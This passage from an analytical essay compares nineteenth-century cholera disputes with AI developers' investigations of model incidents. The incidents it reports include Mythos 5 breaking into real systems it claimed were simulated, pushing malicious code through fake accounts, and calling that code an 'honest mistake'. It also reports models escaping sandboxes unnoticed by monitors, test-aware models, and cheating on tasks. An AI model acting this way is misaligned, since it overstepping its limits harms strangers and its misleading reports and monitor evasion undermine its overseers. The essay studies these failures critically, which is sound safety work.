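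The reruns also removed much of the comfort that Anthropic had taken from the research model. When the company restarted it at the point where it had originally recognised a real company, and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. It might still have stopped eventually. If every ten actions gave it a separate 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the chance that it would stop within a hundred actions would be:

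1 − 0.945¹⁰ = 0.43, or 43 per cent

But a model that has explained away the evidence once may do so again in the same way, and in that case the chance would be lower. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is more accurate.

Some results supported the July reading. When Anthropic rewrote the research model's instructions to let it end a broken exercise without penalty, the model ended the exercise every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but the command to give up didn't work. A better-built exercise would probably have prevented both attacks.

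Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It accepted that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for it to take part. Further proof that the company was real therefore made almost no difference, and the model acted against the company in 67 per cent of reruns with the proof and 69 per cent without it. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the rate to 23 per cent, with the model only reading in nearly all of those cases, and an order from the operator reduced it to zero. When Anthropic asked who had given it permission to enter a real company's system, the model always conceded that it had none, but it questioned whether it had permission without being asked in only 1.5 per cent of reruns.

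### What the model's internals suggested

Anthropic also looked for beliefs that Mythos 5 had not written down, using a tool that translates a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) into ordinary sentences. The model referred to its surroundings as simulated at 234 points in the run. At 44 of those points, or 19 per cent, the translation suggested that the surroundings were real.

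The model may have had doubts it never expressed, but the tool that suggested this sometimes produces false output, and Anthropic called the result inconclusive by itself. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The September verdict doesn't depend on this work, because the reruns are evidence of recklessness whether or not the model had hidden doubts.

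### A monitor that accepted the same excuse

Anthropic uses an AI monitor to read records of its models' work afterwards and flag sabotage or extreme recklessness. When Anthropic tried it on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. It wrongly treated everything as simulated because it relied on the model's chain of thought, and Anthropic had made the same mistake in July for the same reason. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

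Hiding the chain of thought from monitors would not solve the problem, however. The monitor flagged the research model's behaviour only when it could read what the model had written about the harm it was doing. A chain of thought can therefore help a monitor catch misconduct in one run and lead it to excuse misconduct in another. Anthropic says it is making this monitor harder to persuade. It also found that the real-time monitors it had built since the incidents reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and that the filters on its released model Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents.

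### Do newer models behave better?

Anthropic next built simulated versions of the exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area, and tested eight models on them. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model did anything such as fake an identity, deceive a person or break into an outside system. It used a separate set of ordinary software and data tasks to measure how often a model tried to get out of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

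| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action (%) | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

The newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise, at about 30 per cent against about 80, where lower is better. But they did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so the figures show a return to roughly normal after an unusually bad model rather than steady progress. The sandbox results look more like a trend. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 did worst in all the replications, although on Anthropic's own chart Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often.

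The percentages are hard to apply to real use. The AI program that ran the exercises was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often a model in real use meets an impossible task with unclear limits. In every severely harmful run, the model had also written that its surroundings were fake in some way, and this time it was right. Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76 per cent of its harmful runs, and in the rest it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors. The exercises can't show whether these models would do the same to people they accepted as real.

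### Where the fault came from

Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it did find a decision it regrets. It had prepared a few training exercises in which a task becomes impossible and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and another without them, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it.

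Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake. People's preference for one version had outweighed a faint warning about it, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o update a year earlier. In a later experiment, Anthropic trained a copy with a wider range of such exercises and scored its biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The copy's median score was 2, compared with 4 for the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had chosen.

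This is fairly good evidence that the exercises help. It is weaker evidence about the original choice, because Anthropic had also penalised the version it chose, but not the other, for asking unnecessary questions. A model that has learned not to ask might also be less likely to check whether it has permission, though Anthropic did not test this.

### How narrow was the misbehaviour?

Anthropic still argued in September that the misbehaviour had been limited. It said the models had never stopped working on the exercise they were given, and some had tried to abandon it. Each had acted alone, and none had tried to hide what it was doing. The company thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack and several safeguards would stand in the way. It called the incidents more severe examples of faults it already knew about, rather than a new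 kind of misalignment.

Most of this describes the four incidents fairly, and it matters because a model that recklessly pursues its assigned task is a different problem from one with plans of its own. The claim about ordinary use has weaker support. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, which involved no hacking assignment, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59 per cent of runs. The tasks could not be completed by permitted means, but people do sometimes give models impossible tasks. The September report also left out another incident, in which Mythos 5 did deceive people.

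### The UK institute's incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered this incident in its own tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI's security team saw data leaving a test system through an anonymity network on 28 July. AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

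This time the total number of runs is known. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The remaining run with such actions was one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried to solve its exercise by permitted means and failed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model then submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and used fake accounts to press for its approval. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the model called it an "honest mistake", pretended to correct it and tried to put it back. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI has also been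 checking its older records, and had scanned about 40,000 when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Faulty test design contributed here too. AISI deliberately switched the internet connection on and the models' safeguards off, and it acknowledged that its "design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour" to some degree. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the route to the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried to attack along that route in seven of ten such runs. The mistake explains why the model was stuck, but not why it disobeyed the instruction.

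Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis on 23 October. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and, as XenoSpectrum reports, rated it about as serious as the PyPI incident. Anthropic's earlier statement that the models had not tried to conceal anything remains true of the four incidents, but not of Mythos 5's record as a whole.

AISI (2026) said it studied the model's alignment because people increasingly leave models to carry out long tasks without supervision. The technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes simulated replications of the original test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.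 This agrees with what Anthropic had found by rerunning the PyPI attack, although the two groups studied different incidents with different methods. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, but the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. Anthropic had done the opposite in July, counting the models' statements about a simulation heavily in their favour. Evaluators who follow the recommendation will sometimes raise a false alarm, because some models really will be playing along with what they correctly believe is a game. Anthropic and AISI also disagree about why newer models attacked less in the replications. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out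 that the models were cautious because they suspected a test.

### METR's investigation

Anthropic's September conclusion is still a company's judgment of its own product. But Anthropic has published the record of the Mythos 5 run so that others can check that part of the analysis, and it has commissioned an independent investigation from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had asked for this kind of inquiry after OpenAI's disclosure. The Decoder reported that METR wanted companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. The aim would be to find out what "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how training and use had produced them.

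The agreement with Anthropic covers all four incidents. It gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators. It was to run for eight weeks at first, with an option to extend. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in mid-October that METR's researchers had received the same access to internal systems as employees.

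METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December 2026, but it published two other assessments of Anthropic that autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's August risk report, without the new access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but removed nothing.

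The other assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to tell readers about the removals, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

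## When it is reasonable to discount a surprising finding

Doctors in 1849 had good reason to be wary of anyone who announced the cause of cholera. Twenty-nine days after Snow's pamphlet appeared, William Budd published a book saying that he and other Bristol doctors had found the cause, a fungus that turned up consistently in patients' stools. Budd had reasoned his way to much the same theory as Snow, but he also had the fungus to show people, so his version could easily have looked stronger.

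The work had begun in July, when the Bristol Medico-Chirurgical Society formed a committee to examine cholera discharges under the microscope. Swayne, a committee member, described the discovery in The Lancet on 6 October. He and a colleague named Brittan had found peculiar cells "almost invariably in the evacuations of cholera only". Brittan had also found them in the air of an infected place, and Budd in the water.

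Anyone with a microscope could check this claim by looking for the cells in the stools of cholera patients and of other people. On 17 October, Baly and Gull gave the College of Physicians' Cholera Committee their assessment in *Report on the nature and import of certain microscopic bodies*. The microscopist Busk addressed the Microscopical Society in London, and the Athenæum joked that he had "performed the funeral obsequies of the cholera fungus". It added that nobody learns to use a microscope in a few weeks. *The Bristol Microscopical Society, versus the President of the Microscopical Society*, a letter in The Lancet on 27 October, protested at this slur on three industrious members. The fungus was still soon discredited, and Eyler notes that Snow never endorsed it.

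The microscopists were right to reject the fungus on the evidence they had at the time, because Swayne had said where the cells should and should not appear, and other people had looked. Rejecting the fungus did not refute Budd's idea about swallowing, and he later became famous for showing that water carries typhoid. But anyone who remembered the episode had reason to be wary in 1855, when Hassall reported finding vibrios, the actual cause of cholera, in cholera discharges.

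### Three readers of the same study

Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is a way to calculate how far a new result should change a belief. It needs three numbers: how probable the new theory seemed beforehand, how probable the result is if the new theory is true, and how probable the result is if the old theory is true. Writing P for probability, and reading the upright line as "if":

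P(new | result) = P(new) × P(result | new) / [P(new) × P(result | new) + P(old) × P(result | old)]

Suppose a reader gives a new theory a 5 per cent chance of being true. A study then reports a result that has a 90 per cent chance of occurring if the new theory is true and a 10 per cent chance if the old one is. In 1,000 such cases, the new theory would be true in 50, and the result would appear in 45 of those. It would also appear in 95 of the 950 cases where the old theory is true. The reader should therefore raise the new theory's chance of being true to 45/140, or 32 per cent. That is a large increase for one study, but the old theory is still more likely.

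A second reader thinks there is an even chance that the study is worthless, in which case its result was no better than a coin toss. For this reader, the probability of the result is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 if the new theory is true, and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it is false. The reader's belief in the theory therefore rises from 5 to 11 per cent.

A third reader trusts the study completely but decides that the result had a probability of 0.8 under the old theory, properly understood. This reader's belief in the new theory rises only to 5.6 per cent.

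After one study, the distrustful reader and the reader who stretched the old theory don't look very different. They separate as more studies arrive with the same result. It is easiest to follow this with odds, which start at 1 to 19 for a 5 per cent belief. Each study multiplies the odds by the probability of the result under the new theory divided by its probability under the old one. That ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the trusting reader, 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 for the distrustful one, and 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 for the one who stretched the theory. After five studies:

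- Distrust: 2.33⁵ / 19 = 3.64, which is a belief of 3.64/4.64, or 78 per cent.
- Stretched theory: 1.125⁵ / 19 = 0.095, which is a belief of 0.095/1.095, or 8.7 per cent.

| Reader | After one study | After two | After five | Studies needed to pass 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the study | 32% | 81% | 99.97% | 2 |
| Thinks it may be worthless | 11% | 22% | 78% | 4 |
| Stretches the old theory | 5.6% | 6.2% | 8.7% | 25 |

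A reader who distrusts the data learns from it slowly, but can learn faster once someone repairs the fault that caused the distrust, as Snow did when he obtained the missing house counts. A reader whose theory fits any result learns almost nothing, and better data would not help because this reader never doubted the data.

Stretching the old theory is reasonable if it really did make the result likely, and the third reader is then right to learn almost nothing from the result. But a theory that gives one result a probability of 0.8 can give the opposite result only 0.2, so an honestly stretched theory gains less support when the opposite result occurs. Had the study come out against the new theory, the third reader's belief in the new theory would have fallen to 2.6 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for a reader who had not stretched the old theory. The medical committee of 1855 never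 said which facts its own theory could not have explained.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The example assumes that one of two theories must be true, so Farr's view in 1866, that cholera spread by several routes, with water by far the largest, would need its own row. It also assumes that the reader fixes the probabilities before seeing the result, and hears about failed studies as well as successful ones.

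The most important assumption is that the five studies are independent, meaning that a fault in one does not make a fault in another more likely. Suppose instead that all five used the same instrument, which has an even chance of being broken and giving the same answer every time. The distrustful reader's belief after five studies would then be about 10 per cent, no more than one study could justify. When Anthropic's analysts and its monitor both accepted Mythos 5's talk of a simulation, their agreement added very little evidence, because both relied on the same chain of thought.

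### Doubts about the evidence of AI risk

Some of the sharpest criticism of research on dangerous AI behaviour comes from people who take the danger seriously. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares studies of scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes.

The ape language research had begun with great excitement. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and analyzed every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without knowing it. Nobody had worked out how often an ape signing more or less at random, in the hope of food, would produce what looked like a phrase.

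Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has relied on anecdotes in the same way. Their best example is the often repeated story that GPT-4 lied to a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit while trying to hire him to get past a test meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model couldn't browse. Summerfield and colleagues also suspect that a small, close-knit group of researchers who worry about AI may read too much into what they see. An AI developer's stake in its product creates the same problem in the opposite direction, by encouraging it to read too little into evidence of risk.

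Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about missing controls is more serious. In one study of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), the researchers told the model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did, as any model that follows instructions would. In a well-known test in which a model blackmails an employee, the designers acknowledged that they had closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless story. If a model also wavers when it is told to recommend one dessert and told that another is better, its wavering over a shutdown command may be weak evidence of self-preservation.

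In the terms of the Bayesian example, the critics are arguing that the ratio is close to 1, because a harmless model would behave this way nearly as often as a dangerous one. This looks like the third reader's argument, but the critics have better grounds for it. People already knew that models follow instructions, and could have predicted these results from that. The critics also named controls that could prove them wrong, and they accepted evidence that their objection couldn't explain. When the OpenAI model o3 was losing at chess, it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games, and the critics agreed that this was hacking.

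Their argument is strongest against estimates of how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use. It is weaker against the claim that a model can misbehave, since one clear case can establish that. They say plainly that they are not dismissing the risk and want better methods because it may be real.

### Models that suspect a test

The apes did not know what Terrace was studying, but recent AI models often write that they may be in a test, and sometimes write what the test might be for.

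In December 2026 the AI Security Institute described how common it has become for models to consider whether they are being evaluated. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 per cent of runs in one test before release, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

This weakens reassuring results, because a model may behave well only when it suspects a test. Imagine an unsafe model that misbehaves in half of all runs when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. If it never suspects a test, the chance of ten clean runs in a row is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, so ten clean runs would be excellent evidence of safety. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of runs, it misbehaves in only 2 per cent of all runs, and the chance of ten clean runs is 0.98¹⁰, or about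 82 per cent, so they would be almost no evidence of safety. Mythos 5.2 may be nothing like this imaginary model, since wondering about a test is different from acting on the suspicion, but its clean runs alone can't show that it is safe.

At least one recent model seems to cheat less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When the instructions began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7 per cent. The same statement barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and covered only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

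A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about what the test was measuring. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real use.

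Hsu and Arnesen also tested this in an experiment. Telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose shifted the results substantially in one direction, and telling them a wrong purpose shifted the results substantially in the other. That may explain why peralice's line had such an effect, since it mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which nearly revealed the purpose.

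Test awareness can make a model look safer or less safe than it is, depending on the test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 models with downloadable weights and concluded that good behaviour in tests overstates how safe a model will be afterwards. But the models' rate of outright refusal was 5.8 percentage points lower when a request was framed as hypothetical, so a test with that framing would make them look less safe than they are. Adjusting every result in the same direction would therefore not correct for test awareness.

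### Suspicion that a model does not write down

Evaluators could handle this more easily if models always wrote down their suspicions that they were being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for an internal signal of such suspicion in six models with downloadable weights. Given one prompt from a test and one from a real conversation, the signal would pick out the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no awareness of a test, and the signal barely helped predict which answers would.

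A signal that separates test prompts from real ones may only reflect a difference in style. Summerfield and colleagues objected to an earlier study of this kind that a program can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Heidari and colleagues partly answer this objection, because strengthening the signal made some models mention a test more often.

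Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how a model reaches its answers. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. According to the 凤凰网科技 report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed six-minute problems. The report also describes a test in simulated sandboxes, where the monitor could see only the model's actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, against less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The absence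 of an alarm from such a monitor is therefore weaker evidence of good conduct than it used to be.

Some evaluators have chosen not to draw a conclusion. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model talked about being tested too often for the results to be reliable. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their study for a similar reason.

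Anthropic has measured test awareness in more detail than its effects. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic's tools linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its audit records for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 per cent for Opus 5. The company said little about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. It could start to measure this by running the same task with and without a clue, as peralice did. OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between tests and real use.

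### What survives the doubts

Later work on Mythos 5 met several of the demands that Summerfield and colleagues had made, though it was not a reply to them. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the model would stop attacking a software maintainer once it had enough evidence that he was a real person. In a long run, a model works partly from a summary of what it has already done. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real to this summary, then either let the model carry on or asked it about the attack. The questions served as a control, because the answers showed what the model could work out from the same information.

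With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every observed run. When a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" was also added, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Confusion about the facts is a poor explanation for these attacks, though the wording of the question affected the results. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they had answered that an attack would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in three models.

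The researchers also examined the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often inferred that he was an AI because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the ratio is about 1 and the file is no evidence either way. Every argument the researchers judged clearly invalid favoured the conclusion that he was simulated.

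Järviniemi and colleagues point out that some models write that they are in a simulation even in real use. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards this conclusion when unsure because much of their training takes place in simulations. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by saying that the website or application was fake. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card because this was "a sandbox anyway". The model was in a sandbox, but the same habit would do harm if it mistook a real website or application for a fake one.

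Artificial tests can also miss a real fault. Anthropic says its audits before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found in Mythos 5. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. A developer that discounts alarming results because the tests are artificial should also discount reassuring results from such tests.

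Researchers can answer most of the objections in *Lessons from a Chimp* with counts, controls and more realistic tasks. "It was only a test" can become impossible to answer if a developer says it about every bad result and never says what result it would accept.

### Acting before anyone is sure

A town or a company often has to decide what to do while the evidence is still in dispute. The usual rule is to act when the probability of harm, multiplied by its size, is greater than the cost of acting:

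p × H > C

Here p is the probability that the warning is correct, H is the harm that acting would prevent if the warning is correct, and C is the loss that acting would cause, in the same units as H. Someone can follow this rule without believing the warning. Suppose a member of the Soho parish board had stretched the bad-air theory as far as the third reader did, and gave Snow's explanation a probability of only 5.6 per cent. Suppose also that the pump would kill 50 more people if Snow was right. The expected loss from leaving the pump alone was then 0.056 × 50 = 2.8 deaths, while removing the handle would have made people walk further to another pump. Even this doubter should have voted to remove the handle, whether or not doing so later turned out to have saved anyone.

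Disagreement about the evidence matters more when acting is expensive. The rule is equivalent to p > C/H, so the developer should act once the probability it assigns to the fault exceeds the cost of acting divided by the harm. Suppose an AI developer can delay a release for two weeks to investigate a warning, and releasing the model with the fault would do $500 million of harm. If the delay costs $20 million, the threshold is 4 per cent, and all three readers of the single study should favour waiting. If it costs $100 million, the threshold rises to 20 per cent, and only the trusting reader should favour waiting.

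Real cases are rarely this simple. Acting may prevent only part of the harm, in which case H should include only that part. Delay can also do harm, for instance if customers keep using an older and worse model. And if someone sets H high enough, even a tiny probability will seem to justify any precaution, however drastic, so the rule is of little use when nobody can estimate H to within a factor of a thousand. It is more useful for small precautions, such as running one more test or releasing the model to a few customers first, because a rough estimate is usually enough to justify them.

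The same rule applies when a model can't tell whether its surroundings are real. During the PyPI attack, Mythos 5 several times responded to signs that it was on the real internet by noting that its next step would work either way. That was true, but the step could harm strangers if the systems were real. Stopping would only have left an exercise unfinished, so even a small chance that the systems were real was reason enough to stop.

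## What made some dismissals last and others end

In 1856 John Simon published figures that strongly supported John Snow, but ten years later he was still fitting such evidence into older ideas about foul air and soil. Anthropic's first explanation of its models' break-ins lasted 41 days. Despite this difference, Simon and Anthropic were both judging evidence against a view they already held, could make the evidence fit that view, and had a reputation to protect.

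The table compares six cases on nine conditions that might help a dismissal last. In the cholera cases, the prevailing view is that the disease comes mainly from foul air or soil. In the AI cases, it is that a model is fit to release or, for the break-ins, that the model made an honest mistake. Some entries were hard to decide.

| Condition | Snow's first argument, 1849–54 | South London figures, 1855–56 | East London, 1866 | GPT-4o, 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Claude break-ins, 2026 |
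|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevailing view could absorb the finding | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Judges already held that view | Yes | Yes | Most did | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No demonstrated mechanism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Real defects in the evidence | Yes | Yes, mostly repaired in 1856 | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claim stronger than the evidence | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Perhaps | No |
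| Remedy seemed the same either way | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Someone would lose money or standing | Standing | Standing | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Years until the next good test | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outsiders lacked data | Partly | Partly | Partly | Until release | Partly | Yes |
| **How long the dismissal lasted** | Five years, while the evidence was weak | Twenty years or more | Up to twenty years | Days | Never complete | 41 days |

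Of the nine conditions, only the wait for the next test fully separates the long dismissals from the short ones, though the similarity of the remedies comes close. This is weak evidence that either condition matters, because anything else that changed between 1866 and 2025 would separate the cases just as well. The table also has only six cases, three of them from one dispute involving many of the same people, while nine yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2⁹ = 512 ways.

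### Conditions that nearly every case shared

Defects in the evidence explain why people set a finding aside at first, but not why only some of the dismissals lasted, since all six findings had such defects. Simon kept his theory even after he and Snow had both supplied the missing house counts in 1856, while Anthropic changed its verdict after adding reruns to its reading of the records. The Bristol cholera fungus is a counter-example, because the defect was fatal to the claim and doctors were right never to return to it.

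A demonstrated mechanism helps to end a dismissal, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Farr blamed East London's water when nobody could find cholera matter in it. Pettenkofer accepted Koch's bacterium but kept his soil theory. Anthropic revised its reading of the break-ins without finding a single root cause, though by then it had part of a mechanism. In an experiment of a kind Snow could not have run, it had deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's released models did nothing as bad. Anthropic doesn't think that cheating in training is the only cause.

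In every case, most or all of the judges started from the prevailing view. The 1855 committee's dismissal is the clearest example of one that lasted under such judges, since all five members had ties to sanitary reform. But Farr, who sat on that committee and had a law of his own to defend, changed his mind in 1866. Simon had the same figures and did not change his mind, so the conditions in the table can't predict what any one person will do.

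Dismissals didn't last longer when money was at stake. The committee sold no water, but its dismissal outlasted those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were judging their own products and reversed themselves within weeks. The East London Water Company had more to lose than anyone in 1866, and its denial about unfiltered water was discredited by Christmas, partly because people distrusted the company. A commercial interest may do more harm earlier, by influencing what a company investigates.

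People sometimes dismiss evidence without a theory to justify doing so. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training exercises faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged some as faulty, but human reviewers dismissed some of those flags as false alarms, and flawed exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. Haste seems the most likely explanation. During a freeze of about a month that began in April, the company flagged more than 10 per cent of its exercises and reinstated them only after repairs.

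Snow's insistence on a single explanation also helped his critics. They could attack his theory that cholera spread only through water, which went further than his evidence, and feel that they had dealt with the rest of his argument. Greenhalgh quotes The Lancet's remark that he had been "riding his hobby very hard" and had fallen down a gully-hole. But modest claims can be dismissed too. The people who tested GPT-4o said only that it felt slightly off, and OpenAI overrode them.

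### A theory that fits and a remedy that seems the same

Anthropic's July interpretation did not last long, even though its theory could accommodate the finding, so such a theory isn't enough by itself to make a dismissal last. It probably helps more when both sides also want the same action taken. John Sutherland, an inspector, thought the dispute over water had no great practical value, so he had little reason to settle it. The law already required the Southwark and Vauxhall company to move its intake, and each improvement in the water made the theoretical question look less urgent.

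The two explanations for the break-ins required different fixes. If only the test set-up was at fault, Anthropic had to close an internet connection and write clearer instructions. If the models were also at fault, it had to change how it trained them. Wrongly blaming only the set-up would have left the fault in models that people were using.

That difference could shrink. Better sandboxes and a monitor that blocks dangerous actions make sense whether a model is confused or reckless, and Anthropic has built both. A developer that trusts its containment may feel, as Sutherland did, that the cause hardly matters. The cause would matter again as soon as someone used the model without those safeguards.

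Pettenkofer is the counter-example. His theory implied cleaning the soil and Koch's implied filtering the water, so the choice between them had obvious practical consequences in Hamburg, but he still didn't change his mind.

### The wait for the next test

After 1849, London's next large cholera epidemics came in 1854 and 1866, and the best later comparison, in Hamburg, came in 1892. By then most of the people who had judged Snow's evidence were dead or retired. Nobody could have arranged an earlier test without giving people cholera, whereas Anthropic only had to rerun a recorded attack.

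Fast tests don't always end a dismissal. Simon's South London results appeared only ten months after the committee's report, but the committee's view persisted. Repeating a test doesn't help either if every run has the same fault, such as a model identifying the run as a likely test.

### Who can see the records?

Farr gave Snow unpublished death records, and anyone could buy the weekly returns. Snow could not have done his South London study without them. The numbers he lacked belonged to private companies, and getting them took two years. With open records, an outsider could make a case, but nobody had to accept it.

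Far fewer people can see the records of AI tests. The developer has them, and so does any contractor or government institute that ran the test. METR has seen Anthropic's internal records under an agreement with the company. The public has the record of one run, the attack in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package. Even developers leave many of their own records unread. Before the break-ins came to light, Anthropic generally used automated reviews of a sample of its test transcripts after the tests ended.

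GPT-4o's faults, by contrast, were visible to anyone who used it. Thousands of people who had never seen OpenAI's tests produced their own evidence within minutes of trying. This is probably the main reason that dismissal ended in days. Evidence from users doesn't help with a model that a company hasn't released or uses only internally, or with a fault that appears once in ten thousand runs.

### The same conditions in the COVID-19 pandemic

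The dispute over how COVID-19 spreads was not used to draw up the list, so it can serve as a test. On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared that the virus was not airborne, except during certain medical procedures, and called claims to the contrary misinformation. It held that people caught the virus from large droplets, which fall to the ground near the patient, or from contaminated surfaces. Many scientists thought, correctly, that people also breathed it in as aerosols, particles small enough to float for hours.

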